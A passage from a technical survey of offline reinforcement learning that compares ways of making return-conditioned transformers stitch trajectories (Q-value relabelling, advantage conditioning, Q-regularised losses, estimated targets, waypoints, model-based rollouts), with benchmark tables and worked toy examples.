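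Maze2D has longer routes, and a planner with hidden waypoints produced its logs. The table also includes a variant with discounted labels, which Yamagata and colleagues tried only with the sparse reward.

| Maze2D task | CQL | Decision Transformer | Relabelled | Relabelled, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
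| umaze, dense | 72.7 | −6.8 | 58.6 | |
| medium, dense | 70.9 | 31.5 | 42.3 | |
| large, dense | 90.9 | 45.3 | 62.2 | |

Without discounting, relabelling improved the Decision Transformer in every maze, but it still did worse than CQL in all of them. In a fourth layout without inner walls, where the logs already contain good trajectories, relabelling made no real difference (190.1, compared with 196.4 for the ordinary Decision Transformer).

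Much of the remaining gap arose because CQL's values were discounted and the logged returns were not. With CQL's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 315 steps away, the length of a good run in the large maze, counts for only about 4% of its size. A discounted value therefore rarely exceeds a positive logged return, and where it replaces a 0, the new label is still tiny.

Yamagata and colleagues remedied this by discounting the labels too, multiplying the larger of $R_t$ and $V(s_t)$ by $\gamma$ at every step. They kept $\gamma$ at 0.99 in the two smaller mazes and raised it to 0.999 in the large one, where a reward 315 steps away keeps about 73% of its size. With these labels, the policy roughly matched CQL in all three mazes. It still took a window of past steps as input, so the history problem cannot have been the main obstacle in these mazes.

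The lead over CQL in the large maze (62.0 to 49.6) is less meaningful than it looks. The CQL score comes from the main experiment, which used a discount of 0.99, so the two methods used different discounts. Yamagata and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned such settings with access to the test environment, which a real offline user would not have.

### Delayed rewards and overestimated values

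Relabelling can only be as good as the value function it uses. To test this, Yamagata and colleagues changed the reward on D4RL's locomotion tasks so that the agent receives the whole return at the last step. CQL then has to propagate that reward back through up to about 1,000 steps, whereas the Decision Transformer's labels already include it.

| Data, with delayed reward | CQL | Decision Transformer | Relabelled |
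|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 23.3 | 57.3 | 50.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 1.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.0 | 69.9 | 63.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 7.7 | 50.8 | 38.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.8 | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 3.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

CQL fails on all six datasets. The relabelled policy does not fail with it because the relabelling rule takes a maximum, which ignores value estimates that are too low. Estimates that are too high can still corrupt the labels. Yamagata and colleagues traced the large loss on Walker2d medium-replay to CQL overestimating the value of most states, which led the program to replace correct labels with wrong ones. Raising the conservative weight from 5 to 100 lifted the score from 29.6 to 46.9, still below the ordinary Decision Transformer's 51.6.

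The expanded form of the rule suggests why this failure can be so damaging. Each label is the highest of many estimates, one for every later state in the trajectory, so the first label in a 1,000-step episode is the highest of up to 1,000 estimates. If some estimates are too high by chance, the maximum will tend to select them, and a single overestimate near the end of an episode can raise the labels back to the start.

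A high conservative weight isn't a general solution either, because it makes the values too low to repair anything. In the large maze, CQL scored −2.5 with a weight of 10 and 53.2 with a weight of 1. Choosing the weight would require knowing whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Yamagata and colleagues conclude that their method was the only one of the three to perform well across all the environments. It avoided the complete failures of CQL and of the Decision Transformer, but on the delayed-reward tasks it beat the Decision Transformer only once, by 0.2 points. With the ordinary dense reward, it averaged 53.6 over the same six datasets, against 55.6 for the Decision Transformer and 70.7 for CQL. CQL's values were good enough there to support a much better policy, but relabelling did not improve on the Decision Transformer's average.

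They explain a similar gap in the deletion tests by saying that the relabelled agent is still a Decision Transformer, so anything else that harms a Decision Transformer harms it too. One possibility they suggest is tasks in which the return depends on a few critical states. Another is the unchanged context window.

They also point out that Q-learning methods are usually better at ranking the actions in a state than at estimating the return that will follow. A Q-learning agent needs only the ranking, but relabelling needs accurate estimates because it compares them with logged returns.

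### Conditioning on the advantage

*ACT* (for Advantage-Conditioned Transformer) avoids the comparison with logged returns by replacing the return with the advantage of an action, which is its value relative to the state it was taken in:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The method first learns $Q$ and $V$ with the asymmetric loss from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates actions that aren't in the logs. It then labels every logged step with its advantage and trains a transformer to predict the action from the past states and actions, the current state and that label. At test time, a second network estimates the highest advantage available in the current state, and the policy uses that estimate as its label. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a target return or reduce it as rewards arrive.

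A standard identity shows why asking for a positive advantage should help. If $\pi'$ is the policy whose values the method learned, and $\pi$ is the new policy, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi'}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If every action $\pi$ takes has a positive advantage, the right side is positive and $\pi$ is the better policy. This assumes that the advantages are accurate and that the network produces actions with the requested advantage.

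The two problems are again separate in the three-state example. With correct values, $a_1$ has an advantage of 0 at both $s_0$ and $s_2$, and $a_0$ has an advantage of −1. A Markovian policy conditioned on the highest advantage would succeed every time. But the transformer in *ACT* also conditions on past states and actions. After a start at $s_0$, the logs contain only the advantage −1 at $s_2$, so an advantage of 0 is absent from the data for that history, just as a target of 1 was before.

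On D4RL's locomotion tasks, *ACT* reported the best score among the sequence models on eight of nine datasets. On the ninth, Walker2d medium-replay, it scored 56.1, below both its own run of the Decision Transformer (59.4) and CQL (77.2). Part of the improvement on the other eight came from a new architecture. The same method was unstable with the Decision Transformer's original architecture and did worse on the two Hopper datasets tested.

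That paper's comparison with relabelling is also unreliable. Its dense-reward table lists scores for the Q-learning Decision Transformer that match the delayed-reward scores above in five of six cases and differ by a single digit in the sixth. For example, it lists 29.6 on Walker2d medium-replay, but Yamagata and colleagues reported 58.2 with the dense reward.

Conditioning on the advantage handles luck better than relabelling because a Q-value averages over an action's possible outcomes. In the number game *2048*, where new tiles appear at random, the advantage-conditioned policy learned to build a 128 tile in every test game. The Decision Transformer copied lucky episodes and settled on a worse strategy.

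With delayed rewards, *ACT* averaged 81.7 over four datasets, below the Decision Transformer's 88.0 but well above IQL's 62.7 and CQL's 13.4. In this test, it calculated the advantage as the logged return minus $V(s)$, which uses no dynamic programming after the current step. At $s_0$ in the three-state example, this formula gives both actions the same advantage because both returned 0. The version that handles delayed rewards therefore cannot stitch, and the user has to decide in advance which version a task requires.

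*QHyer* (2026) conditions on a Q-value instead of an advantage and estimates it directly from the logs with a generative model. Its stitching evidence includes a plot of paths through the medium AntMaze, where both *QHyer* and IQL reach the goal. This is weak evidence of stitching because the AntMaze logs contain complete routes. The doubt about GCReinSL also applies to *QHyer*, since a model that fits the logged futures exactly gives no value to a join that no logged trajectory makes.

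### Putting the value function in the training loss

The methods described so far change the policy's inputs. Other methods leave the return-to-go unchanged and add a term to the training loss that favors high-value actions.

The critic in such a method must itself be able to stitch. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic that predicts the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the return after an action. With $\hat{a}$ for the policy's action and $R$ for the logged return-to-go, the policy's loss is

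$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \alpha\, L\!\left(\frac{R - \mu(\hat{a})}{\sigma(\hat{a})}\right)$$

where $L$ is a lopsided squared error like the one in IQL. The second term pushes the policy toward actions whose expected return is at least as high as the target. But the critic learns from logged returns, without dynamic programming. In the three-state example it would predict 0 for both actions at $s_0$, so it would give the policy no reason to prefer the right one.

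The critic does help when luck affects returns. Wang and colleagues tested it on a two-action problem like the one described earlier, which no target return can solve, and the critic-guided policy came close to the best possible score. On AntMaze, they reported results only for the two umaze datasets, where the critic-guided policy scored 71.0 on both, compared with 61.0 and 55.0 for their Decision Transformer. Neither the two-action problem nor umaze is a strong test of stitching.

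In *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024) dismiss the Q-learning Decision Transformer as "simple data augmentation" that still leaves the policy with unmatched returns at test time. Their own method, QT, trains a critic by dynamic programming and adds the term $-\alpha\, Q(s, \hat{a})$ to the Decision Transformer's loss. This trains the policy to choose actions that have high Q-values while staying close to the logged ones.

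QT also changes how the policy acts. The program tries several target returns instead of one. The transformer proposes an action for each, and the program takes the one with the highest Q-value from the critic. The target return now serves mainly to generate different proposals.

Hu and colleagues report that QT scored 105.4, 172.0 and 240.1 in the three sparse Maze2D mazes, compared with 57.3, 13.3 and 31.0 for relabelling without discounting. On AntMaze, they used the older v0 data and left out the "play" datasets. QT scored 59.3 on medium-diverse and 53.3 on large-diverse, where the Decision Transformer scored 0.

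These results depend on the weight given to the critic's Q-term in the loss. On Walker2d medium-replay with the ordinary reward, raising this weight from 0.01 to 2 improved the score from 88.0 to 98.5. With delayed rewards, the same change lowered it from 78.5 to 8.5. Hu and colleagues chose the weight separately for each dataset, from 0.001 to 5. Unreliable values cause the same problem here as in relabelling, and choosing a weight without test episodes is just as hard.

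### Q-aid where the logged trajectory was poor

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set this weight according to the quality of each logged trajectory. They are the group behind the Decision ConvFormer, and their method is called QCS, for Q-Aided Conditional Supervised Learning. It follows from an experiment in which they compared the Decision Transformer with a "max-Q" policy, which simply picks the action with the highest learned Q-value:

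| Data | Decision Transformer | Max-Q policy |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 91.4 | −4.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.1 | 1.8 |
| Walker2d, expert | 109.2 | −0.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 36.6 | 52.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 82.7 | 92.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.6 | 91.2 |

The max-Q policy does better on the mixed data but fails completely on the expert data. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to how little an expert's actions vary. In any given state, the expert's actions are nearly identical and have nearly the same value. A network can fit those values by assigning the same value to every action, including terrible ones.

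They checked this with a simulated car on a line, which earns 100 for reaching the middle and is penalized for large movements. The problem is small enough to calculate the true Q-values exactly. They trained one network on actions within 0.5 of the best action and another on actions within 0.05. The first recovered the true values well, while the second gave nearly the same value to every action in a state. Both networks trained on the true Q-values, so the narrow range of actions was enough to cause the failure without any error from Q-learning.

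QCS therefore relies on imitation when a logged trajectory was good and on the Q-function when it was poor. Its loss, for a context of $K$ steps, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \big\|a_{t+j} - \pi(\tau_{t:t+j})\big\|^2 - \lambda\big(R^* - R(\tau)\big)\, Q\big(s_{t+j},\, \pi(\tau_{t:t+j})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi(\tau_{t:t+j})$ is the action the policy outputs from the window so far, $R(\tau)$ is the return of the whole trajectory, and $R^*$ is the best return, taken from an expert dataset or the logs. $Q$ is a Q-function pretrained with IQL and then frozen. For a trajectory with the best return, the second term vanishes, so the policy only imitates. The lower a trajectory's return, the more the policy follows the Q-function.

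Unlike a new label, this loss can overcome a misleading history. The three-state example shows how if the action is a number $x$ between 0 ($a_0$) and 1 ($a_1$) and the Q-value rises linearly from 0 to 1. In logged trajectories that start at $s_0$ and reach $s_2$, the action at $s_2$ is always 0 and the return is 0. The loss there is $x^2 - \lambda x$, which is smallest at $x = \lambda/2$. Once $\lambda$ reaches 2, the policy takes $a_1$, even though every logged agent with that history took $a_0$. At $s_0$, where the logged agents were evenly split between the two actions, $\lambda = 1$ is enough.

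This works because the Q-value depends only on the current state and action, so it carries what happened in the other trajectories into a context where the logs contain only the mistake. All the training inputs that resemble the agent's situation at $s_2$ now lead to $a_1$, and it no longer matters whether the network generalises from the targets or from the starting state. (The useful size of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so the value of 2 has no meaning outside this example.)

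QCS has two versions, one conditioned on the return and one on a location the robot reaches later. Kim and colleagues give these success rates on AntMaze:

| Task | Decision Transformer | IQL | QCS with returns | QCS with goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 65.6 | 87.5 | 92.7 | 92.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 51.2 | 62.2 | 72.3 | 82.5 |
| medium-play | 4.3 | 71.2 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| medium-diverse | 1.2 | 70.0 | 79.5 | 75.2 |
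| large-play | 0.0 | 39.6 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| large-diverse | 0.5 | 47.5 | 70.6 | 77.3 |

On the four larger tasks, QCS with returns averages 75.1 and the Decision Transformer averages 1.5. Cloning only the successful runs averages 35.4 on the same data, so better use of the logged successes can't easily explain the whole gain. The lead over IQL is harder to judge because Kostrikov and colleagues published the IQL scores in 2021 for v0 of the data, while QCS used the corrected v2.

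Varying the weight by trajectory raised scores by a few points. On the locomotion tasks, QCS averaged 81.2 on medium data, 82.9 on medium-replay and 106.7 on medium-expert, compared with 74.7, 75.4 and 104.2 for the best of five constant weights. QCS was also less sensitive to its main setting than QT, but raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.5 on Walker2d medium data still lowered QCS's score from 88.2 to 60.7.

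### What the return condition adds to a good value function

If a learned Q-function supplies the stitching, it isn't obvious why the policy should still take a return as input. The answer from Yamagata and colleagues is that value functions are sometimes bad, as on the delayed-reward tasks, and return labels still work there. Kim and colleagues point to the expert data, where imitation kept the policy on course and the Q-function did not. For Hu and colleagues, the conditional transformer keeps the policy close to the logged actions while the Q-values improve on them, and they support this with an ablation on Walker2d medium-replay:

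| Policy | Where the Q-values are used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | nowhere | 32.3 |
| Plain cloning | training and test time | 82.2 |
| Return-conditioned transformer | nowhere | 79.4 |
| Return-conditioned transformer | test time only | 87.6 |
| Return-conditioned transformer | training only | 97.7 |
| Return-conditioned transformer | training and test time | 98.5 |

When both methods used Q-values in the same way, the conditional transformer scored 16 points higher than plain cloning. This is the most direct evidence that the transformer still contributes something, but it comes from one dataset. It also does not isolate the effect of conditioning on return, because the sequence model and its history could have contributed to the gain.

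Most of these arguments support imitation. TD3+BC already combines a Q-term with a penalty for leaving the logged actions, and it has no return input. QT and QCS have the same basic structure with a more capable policy network. The max-Q policy's failure on expert data shows that some penalty of this kind is necessary, but TD3+BC has one and scored between 90 and 110 on the medium-expert datasets.

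The sequence model doesn't seem essential either. Kim and colleagues also built QCS on the Decision Transformer and on a plain feedforward network, and found only a minor difference from the ConvFormer version. Diffusion-QL, which adds a Q-term to a cloned policy and takes no return input, scored 78.6 and 56.6 on the two larger AntMaze datasets that Hu and colleagues tested, while QT scored 59.3 and 53.3.

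Conditioning on return lets a user control how well the agent performs, which a value function cannot replace. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the condition, and their critic-guided policy followed the requested return more closely than the Decision Transformer did. A policy trained with QT's loss still responds to the target. On Walker2d medium-replay, it scored 51.0 with a target of 1,000 and 95.3 with a target of 3,000, and the score barely changed as the target rose to 5,000. For a user who only wants the highest score, the main practical gain is that the exact target matters less.

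## Can a better target or a shorter memory at test time do the job?

Changing the target or the memory at test time can help a policy switch to a better trajectory where two trajectories cross, but it can't teach the policy which earlier action leads to the crossing. Several methods take this approach because it keeps ordinary training on logged returns and needs no Q-function. Most of them replace the user's target and its countdown with an estimate of the best return the logs support from the current state.

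### Estimating the highest logged return

With a small number of states, a program can look up every logged visit to a state and take the highest return-to-go. Continuous states rarely repeat, so a network has to estimate the maximum from similar states. Ordinary squared error would train it to predict the average return. Expectile regression uses a lopsided squared error instead, the same one that IQL uses for its values. For a random return $R$, the $\alpha$-expectile is the number $m$ that minimises

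$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\alpha - \mathbb{1}[R < m]\big|\,(R - m)^2\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.99$, a return above $m$ counts 99 times as much as one equally far below it, so $m$ moves close to the top of the range.

How close it gets depends on how rare the high returns are. If the return is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, then

$$m = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + (1-\alpha)(1-p)}$$

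With $\alpha = 0.99$, the estimate is 0.92 if 10% of the logged visits earned a return of 1, but only 0.5 if 1% did. In *Reinformer*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prove that the expectile never exceeds the highest logged return and approaches it as $\alpha$ approaches 1. But in their experiments, raising $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.999 sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the network overfitted to a few extreme returns.

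*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* objects that an expectile can be a return that no logged trajectory earned. In its example, the logged returns-to-go at one step are 10, 16 and 35. If they are equally common, the 0.99-expectile is about 34.6. A network would probably treat 34.6 like 35, but the problem is more serious when every logged return is 0 or 1 and the estimate is 0.5.

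The paper recommends quantile regression, which uses an absolute error instead of a squared error and so predicts a return that was actually logged. Suppose the environment is deterministic, no two actions in a state tie, and at least a fraction $c$ of the visits to each state earned the highest return there. Then, given enough data, any quantile level $\alpha$ above $1 - c/2$ recovers that return exactly. The user still has to choose $\alpha$ based on how rare good returns are.

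### Forgetting a poor start

Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023), in *Elastic Decision Transformer*, use the expectile to decide how much history the policy should receive. Their model trains much like a Decision Transformer but also learns to estimate the highest return-to-go from histories of different lengths. At each step of a test episode, the program does the following:

1. It estimates the highest return for a range of history lengths, up to 20 steps.
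2. It keeps the length with the highest estimate and discards anything older.
3. It predicts a distribution of returns from the remaining history, shifts it toward high returns, and uses a return from it to choose the action.

In the motivating example, two logged trajectories cross at one state, and only one goes on to earn a high return. If an agent arrives on the poor trajectory, its full history was always followed by a low return in the logged data, but the crossing state alone was sometimes followed by a high one. The estimated return is therefore higher for the short history, so the program drops the earlier steps. An agent that arrives on the good trajectory keeps its longer history.

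The longer history is favored after a good start only because the expectile falls slightly short of the maximum. A short history matches every logged case that a longer one matches, plus others, so its true maximum is at least as high. But the poor returns among those other cases lower its expectile slightly, so the longer history has the higher expectile.

This approach deals directly with the history problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the method in similarly limited terms, as a way to reduce "harmful context anchoring". The best evidence for it comes from running the same model with fixed and variable histories:

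| Data | 20 steps | 5 steps | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 63.6 | 57.8 | 63.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 67.6 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 64.5 | 44.3 | 74.8 |
| Total over eight locomotion datasets | 507.6 | 483.9 | 570.3 |

The table has no column for a fixed history of one step, which would remove the history problem entirely. It therefore doesn't show whether the history length has to vary or whether a very short fixed history would have been enough.

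The use of short histories is also only loosely linked to stitching. Wu and colleagues found that the model used short histories more often on the medium data, where it gained less. They explain that a single policy produced those trajectories, so they cross often but offer little improvement. For the four-legged Ant robot, the pattern was roughly the reverse.

### Letting the target rise

Zhuang and colleagues change the target instead. Their model, Reinformer, reads each time step in the order state, return, action. At test time it first predicts the highest return-to-go from the current state and history, then uses that prediction as the target for the action. The target doesn't depend on the rewards already received, so it can rise when the agent reaches a better trajectory.

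They illustrate this with a small maze laid out much like the three-state example. A failed trajectory from the start (return 0) crosses a successful one from elsewhere (return 1). Reinformer is supposed to predict 0 at the start and 1 at the crossing.

But the prediction at the crossing also depends on the history. If the model's context still includes the start, an accurate prediction is 0, because the only logged trajectory with that history has a return of 0. Their theorem gives the highest return for a particular history, not for the state alone. The example therefore works only if the context no longer includes the start or the network happens to ignore it. Zhuang and colleagues used a context of 2 or 3 steps on AntMaze and report that short contexts generally worked better on low-quality data.

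Reinforced RCSL, the method in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, avoids this difficulty by estimating the target from the state and the time step only. Let $T_\beta$ be the set of trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce, and $g_h(\tau)$ the return-to-go of trajectory $\tau$ at step $h$. The in-distribution optimal return-to-go is

$$f^\star(s,h) = \max\big\{\, g_h(\tau) : \tau \in T_\beta,\ s_h(\tau) = s \,\big\}$$

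and the policy chooses actions with probability $P_\beta(a \mid s, h, f^\star(s,h))$. The target no longer has to fall by each reward received, so the method gives up the consistency condition of the earlier RCSL guarantee.

The paper proves that this policy earns at least as much on average as any policy that keeps to the countdown. In a deterministic environment, as in the earlier guarantee, some logged trajectory has always earned the rest of the target from the current state, so the new target can't be lower than what remains of the old one. If another trajectory earned more from that state, the target and the total both rise.

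"At least as much" is weaker than the abstract's claim that the method can consistently outperform standard RCSL. The paper also assumes that the behaviour policy chooses each action from the current state alone. In a deterministic environment, such a policy can produce every combination of logged steps, so $f^\star$ at the start is already the best return those steps allow, and an ordinary countdown from that target would do just as well. Reinforced RCSL can therefore do better there only if some combinations are missing from the data, because the data are limited or because several policies produced them.

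With limited data, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, as it does for ordinary RCSL. The bound also requires the highest return in each state to be reasonably common. The paper acknowledges that the policy can be arbitrarily bad in random environments, where the highest logged return may be due to luck.

### Choosing the first action

The papers do not apply these methods to the three-state example, but the working is short:

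| Where the agent is | Logged returns-to-go | Highest | Action with that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0 after $a_0$, 0 after $a_1$ | 0 | $a_0$ or $a_1$, equally likely |
| $s_2$, with no memory of the start | 0 after $a_0$, 1 after $a_1$ | 1 | $a_1$ |
| $s_2$, remembering a start at $s_0$ | 0 after $a_0$ | 0 | $a_0$ |

At $s_2$, a new target leads to the right action as long as the policy does not condition on the starting state. Reinforced RCSL takes the right action there because it uses no history. The Elastic Decision Transformer also does, because with $\alpha = 0.99$ its return estimate is about 0.995 for the short history and 0 for the long one, so it uses the short one. Reinformer would fail if its context included $s_0$ and it fitted the data exactly.

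None of this helps at $s_0$, where both actions always led to a return of 0. The agent reaches $s_2$ half the time, so it succeeds half the time. The ordinary countdown never succeeds, and a user could achieve the same half by raising the target by hand.

One half is not a guaranteed minimum either. If $a_0$ gave a reward of only 0.1 at $s_0$, the highest logged return there would be 0.1, and the policy would always take $a_0$ and never reach $s_2$, where a return of 1 was available. The guarantee would still hold because a policy with the ordinary countdown would also get a return of 0.1.

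An example in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* has the same weakness. It has one state, three steps and three logged trajectories, each repeating a single action. The table gives each step's reward, with the return-to-go in brackets.

| Step | Always $a^1$ | Always $a^2$ | Always $a^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 (80) | 65 (81) | 40 (75) |
| 2 | 0 (10) | 15 (16) | 20 (35) |
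| 3 | 10 (10) | 1 (1) | 15 (15) |

Reinforced RCSL conditions on the highest return-to-go at each step, which is 81, then 35, then 15. It therefore takes $a^2$, $a^3$ and $a^3$ and earns 65 + 20 + 15 = 100, above the best logged return of 81. But taking $a^1$ first would earn 70 + 20 + 15 = 105. The method does not select $a^1$ because the agent that took it did badly afterwards, although the new policy would not repeat those mistakes.

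The paper's simulation does not test this weakness. Some trajectories in its data go from the left of a plane to the goal, and others move up from the bottom without reaching it. The agent starts at the bottom. When the first kind made up 10% of the data, the method stitched at $\alpha = 0.95$ but not at 0.85. When it made up 1%, the method needed 0.99. These results support the theory about choosing $\alpha$, but the logged agents at the bottom all moved toward the point where the two kinds of trajectory cross, much as they did in stitch-easy. In stitch-hard, the most common first move was wrong.

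### Passing the returns backwards

The paper also gives a multi-step version that can choose the right first action. It relabels each trajectory from the end to the beginning, several times over. If $f^\star_{k-1}$ is the highest label in each state after $k-1$ passes, pass $k$ sets

$$g_h^{(k)} = r_h + \max\big(f^\star_{k-1}(s_{h+1}, h+1),\ g_{h+1}^{(k)}\big)$$

This resembles the Q-learning Decision Transformer's rule, but uses the highest label from the previous pass instead of a learned value. In the three-state example, one pass changes the label of $a_1$ at $s_0$ from 0 to 1. In the example with three actions, one pass raises the first-step label of $a^1$ from 80 to 105, compared with 100 for $a^2$ and 75 for $a^3$. The policy then chooses correctly in both examples.

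Each pass accounts for one more change of trajectory. For episodes of $H$ steps in a deterministic environment, the paper proves that $H-1$ passes produce the best policy that uses only logged actions. Its introduction presents this as closing a theoretical gap between RCSL and dynamic programming. The proof describes the procedure as exactly dynamic programming in deterministic environments. Values therefore still have to propagate backwards, but the result shows that they can do so through the labels, without a separate Q-function.

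### Scores in the mazes

These methods mostly score low on AntMaze. Wu and colleagues did not report AntMaze scores for the Elastic Decision Transformer, so its scores below come from a replication by Zhuang and colleagues, who report the best scores reached during training. The Reinforced RCSL column shows its transformer version with expectile regression.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Elastic | Reinformer | Reinforced RCSL | IQL |
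|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 64.5 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 72.8 | 84.0 |
| umaze-diverse | 60.5 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 79.5 |
| medium-play | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 2.6 | 78.5 |
| medium-diverse | 0.5 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 83.5 |

In the large mazes, Reinformer reached the goal only once or twice in 100 attempts, so Zhuang and colleagues left those tasks out of their comparison.

According to the Reinformer paper, the medium datasets contain no complete trajectories from start to goal. That is doubtful, because Emmons and colleagues scored 42.1 and 37.2 on the same tasks by cloning only the successful runs. Reinformer scores well below that, so its improvement over the Decision Transformer could come from making better use of logged successes.

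Reinformer isolates the effect of its predicted target by comparing it with a fixed one, the highest return in the dataset. With the predicted target, the score was 70% higher in the two medium mazes. If the percentage refers to their combined score, the average rose from about 7 to 12. The fixed-target version was thus already well ahead of the Decision Transformer, perhaps because of its short context and other settings.

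The zero scores for the Elastic Decision Transformer are less conclusive. Zhuang and colleagues used the highest return in the dataset as the initial target. They found the model highly sensitive to that target and were unsure whether this hurt the results. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, say their model needs no reward information at test time. Even so, the scores do not support the claim by Wang and colleagues in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that the model is one of the methods that overcome the stitching difficulty.

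Reinforced RCSL also reports a much larger gain from adding a Q-function. Training the policy with QT's loss, which includes a learned Q-function, raised the score on medium-diverse from 2.4 to 50.2. The version built on RvS, without a Q-function, scored at most 0.5 in either medium maze. However, estimating the target instead of having to choose one helped on the locomotion tasks, where stitching matters little. RvS with estimated targets totalled 601.9 over nine datasets, compared with 523.7 for the best of three fixed target settings.

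Maze2D is more favourable to Reinformer:

| Task | Decision Transformer | Elastic | Reinformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 18.1 | 35.8 | 57.2 | −8.9 | 42.1 |
| medium | 31.7 | 18.3 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 34.9 |
| large | 35.7 | 26.8 | 47.4 | 23.8 | 61.7 |

Reinformer's total of 190.1 is the highest here and close to the 193.4 of the Q-learning Decision Transformer with discounted labels. The medium score varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 30.9. This shows that a method can do well in these mazes without passing values backwards, but nobody removed the complete routes from the data. The Elastic Decision Transformer's total was almost the same as the ordinary Decision Transformer's.

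### Asking for a place along the way

Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2023), in *Waypoint Transformer*, get much higher AntMaze scores by supplying intermediate goals. They first train a small network $W$ to predict where the logged agent was $K$ steps later, given its current state $s_t$ and a goal $\omega$:

$$\min_W \sum_{\tau \in D} \big\| W(s_t, \omega) - s_{t+K} \big\|^2$$

They then freeze this network and train a transformer to predict actions from recent states and the predicted waypoints. On the AntMaze task they studied most closely, $K = 30$ worked best.

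Their theoretical example is a line of states in which the logged agents often stand still before moving forward. Every run eventually reaches the end, so conditioning on the final goal only reproduces these pauses. Suppose the agents move forward on 10% of steps. If the policy is instead conditioned on being exactly one state further along after 5 steps, it moves on the first step with probability 1/5, because the move is equally likely to happen on any of the 5 steps.

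The example shows how a nearby goal can make imitation more decisive, but it requires no stitching, because every logged run covers the whole line. It also assumes a well-chosen waypoint, whereas the network would learn the logged agents' average progress, which is only half a state in 5 steps.

For locomotion, the researchers used a version of the method that predicts the return-to-go from the current state and the requested return. It is trained with squared error, so its prediction is an average, not a maximum, and a request for 0 in the three-state example would still give a target of 0 at $s_2$. This version scored 88.9 on Hopper medium-replay. The researchers' own run of the Decision Transformer scored 43.3, but other groups have reported 82.7 for it.

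For AntMaze, they used the version with goals:

| Task | RvS with goals | Waypoint Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| umaze | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| umaze-diverse | 60.9 | 71.5 |
| medium-play | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| medium-diverse | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| large-play | 32.4 | 72.5 |
| large-diverse | 36.9 | 72.0 |

The scores in the large mazes are high for a method without dynamic programming, and the waypoints clearly matter. On large-play, the same transformer given only the final goal scored 33.0. Adding waypoints raised the share of attempts that got past the region where trajectories from the start overlap with trajectories to the goal from 45% to 87%.

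Badrinath and colleagues attribute the improvement to stitching, noting that fewer than 5% of the trajectories through either the start or the goal region pass through both. But the waypoint network trains only on states and goals from the same trajectory, so it has no training example for a start and goal that no trajectory connects. It can predict a waypoint between them only by learning from the few complete routes or generalising across nearby locations. In the five-state example of two crossing paths, a network that treated the states as unrelated would have no basis for predicting the crossing.

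Hand-placed waypoints raised the score on large-play from 33.0 to 44.5, far less than learned waypoints did. This suggests that finding the route is only part of the learned waypoints' benefit. Goals about 30 steps ahead may also make each logged action easier to predict.

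## Can new stitched trajectories be made for the policy to imitate?

A return-conditioned policy can imitate a stitched route if its training data contain a complete example of it. Since no logged agent produced one, the example has to come from a learned model of the environment. In a small maze with one join, a Decision Transformer trained on simulated runs beat the best logged trajectory, which it had not done when trained on the logs. But the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with the number of turns the agent must get right. Also, most of the other methods for building stitched trajectories have been used to train different kinds of policy.

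### Simulating a copy of the logged agents

*Free from Bellman Completeness*, which proved that Markovian RCSL cannot always stitch, also proposes a repair called model-based RCSL (MBRCSL). It works as follows:

1. Train a dynamics model to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action.
2. Train a second network to copy the behaviour policy, so that it chooses each action in a state about as often as the logged agents did.
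3. Start from a logged starting state and let the copy act inside the dynamics model until the episode ends.
4. Add up the predicted rewards, and keep the run if the total exceeds the best return in the logs.
5. Repeat until there are enough runs, then train a return-conditioned policy on those runs alone.

MBRCSL's simulated rollouts can stitch trajectories because the cloned behavior policy chooses actions from the current state alone. Where two logged paths cross, it may continue along either one, regardless of which it arrived on. Unlike Q-learning, MBRCSL simulates whole trajectories and calculates their returns directly, so it needs no value estimates and no Bellman-complete network.

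In the three-state example, the copy takes $a_1$ at $s_0$ half the time and $a_1$ at $s_2$ two thirds of the time. A third of the simulated runs from $s_0$ therefore earn the reward, although no logged run from $s_0$ did. Training on the rewarded runs would solve both the label problem and the history problem, because in those runs the step from $s_0$ to $s_2$ has a return-to-go of 1 and the history "started at $s_0$, now at $s_2$" is always followed by $a_1$.

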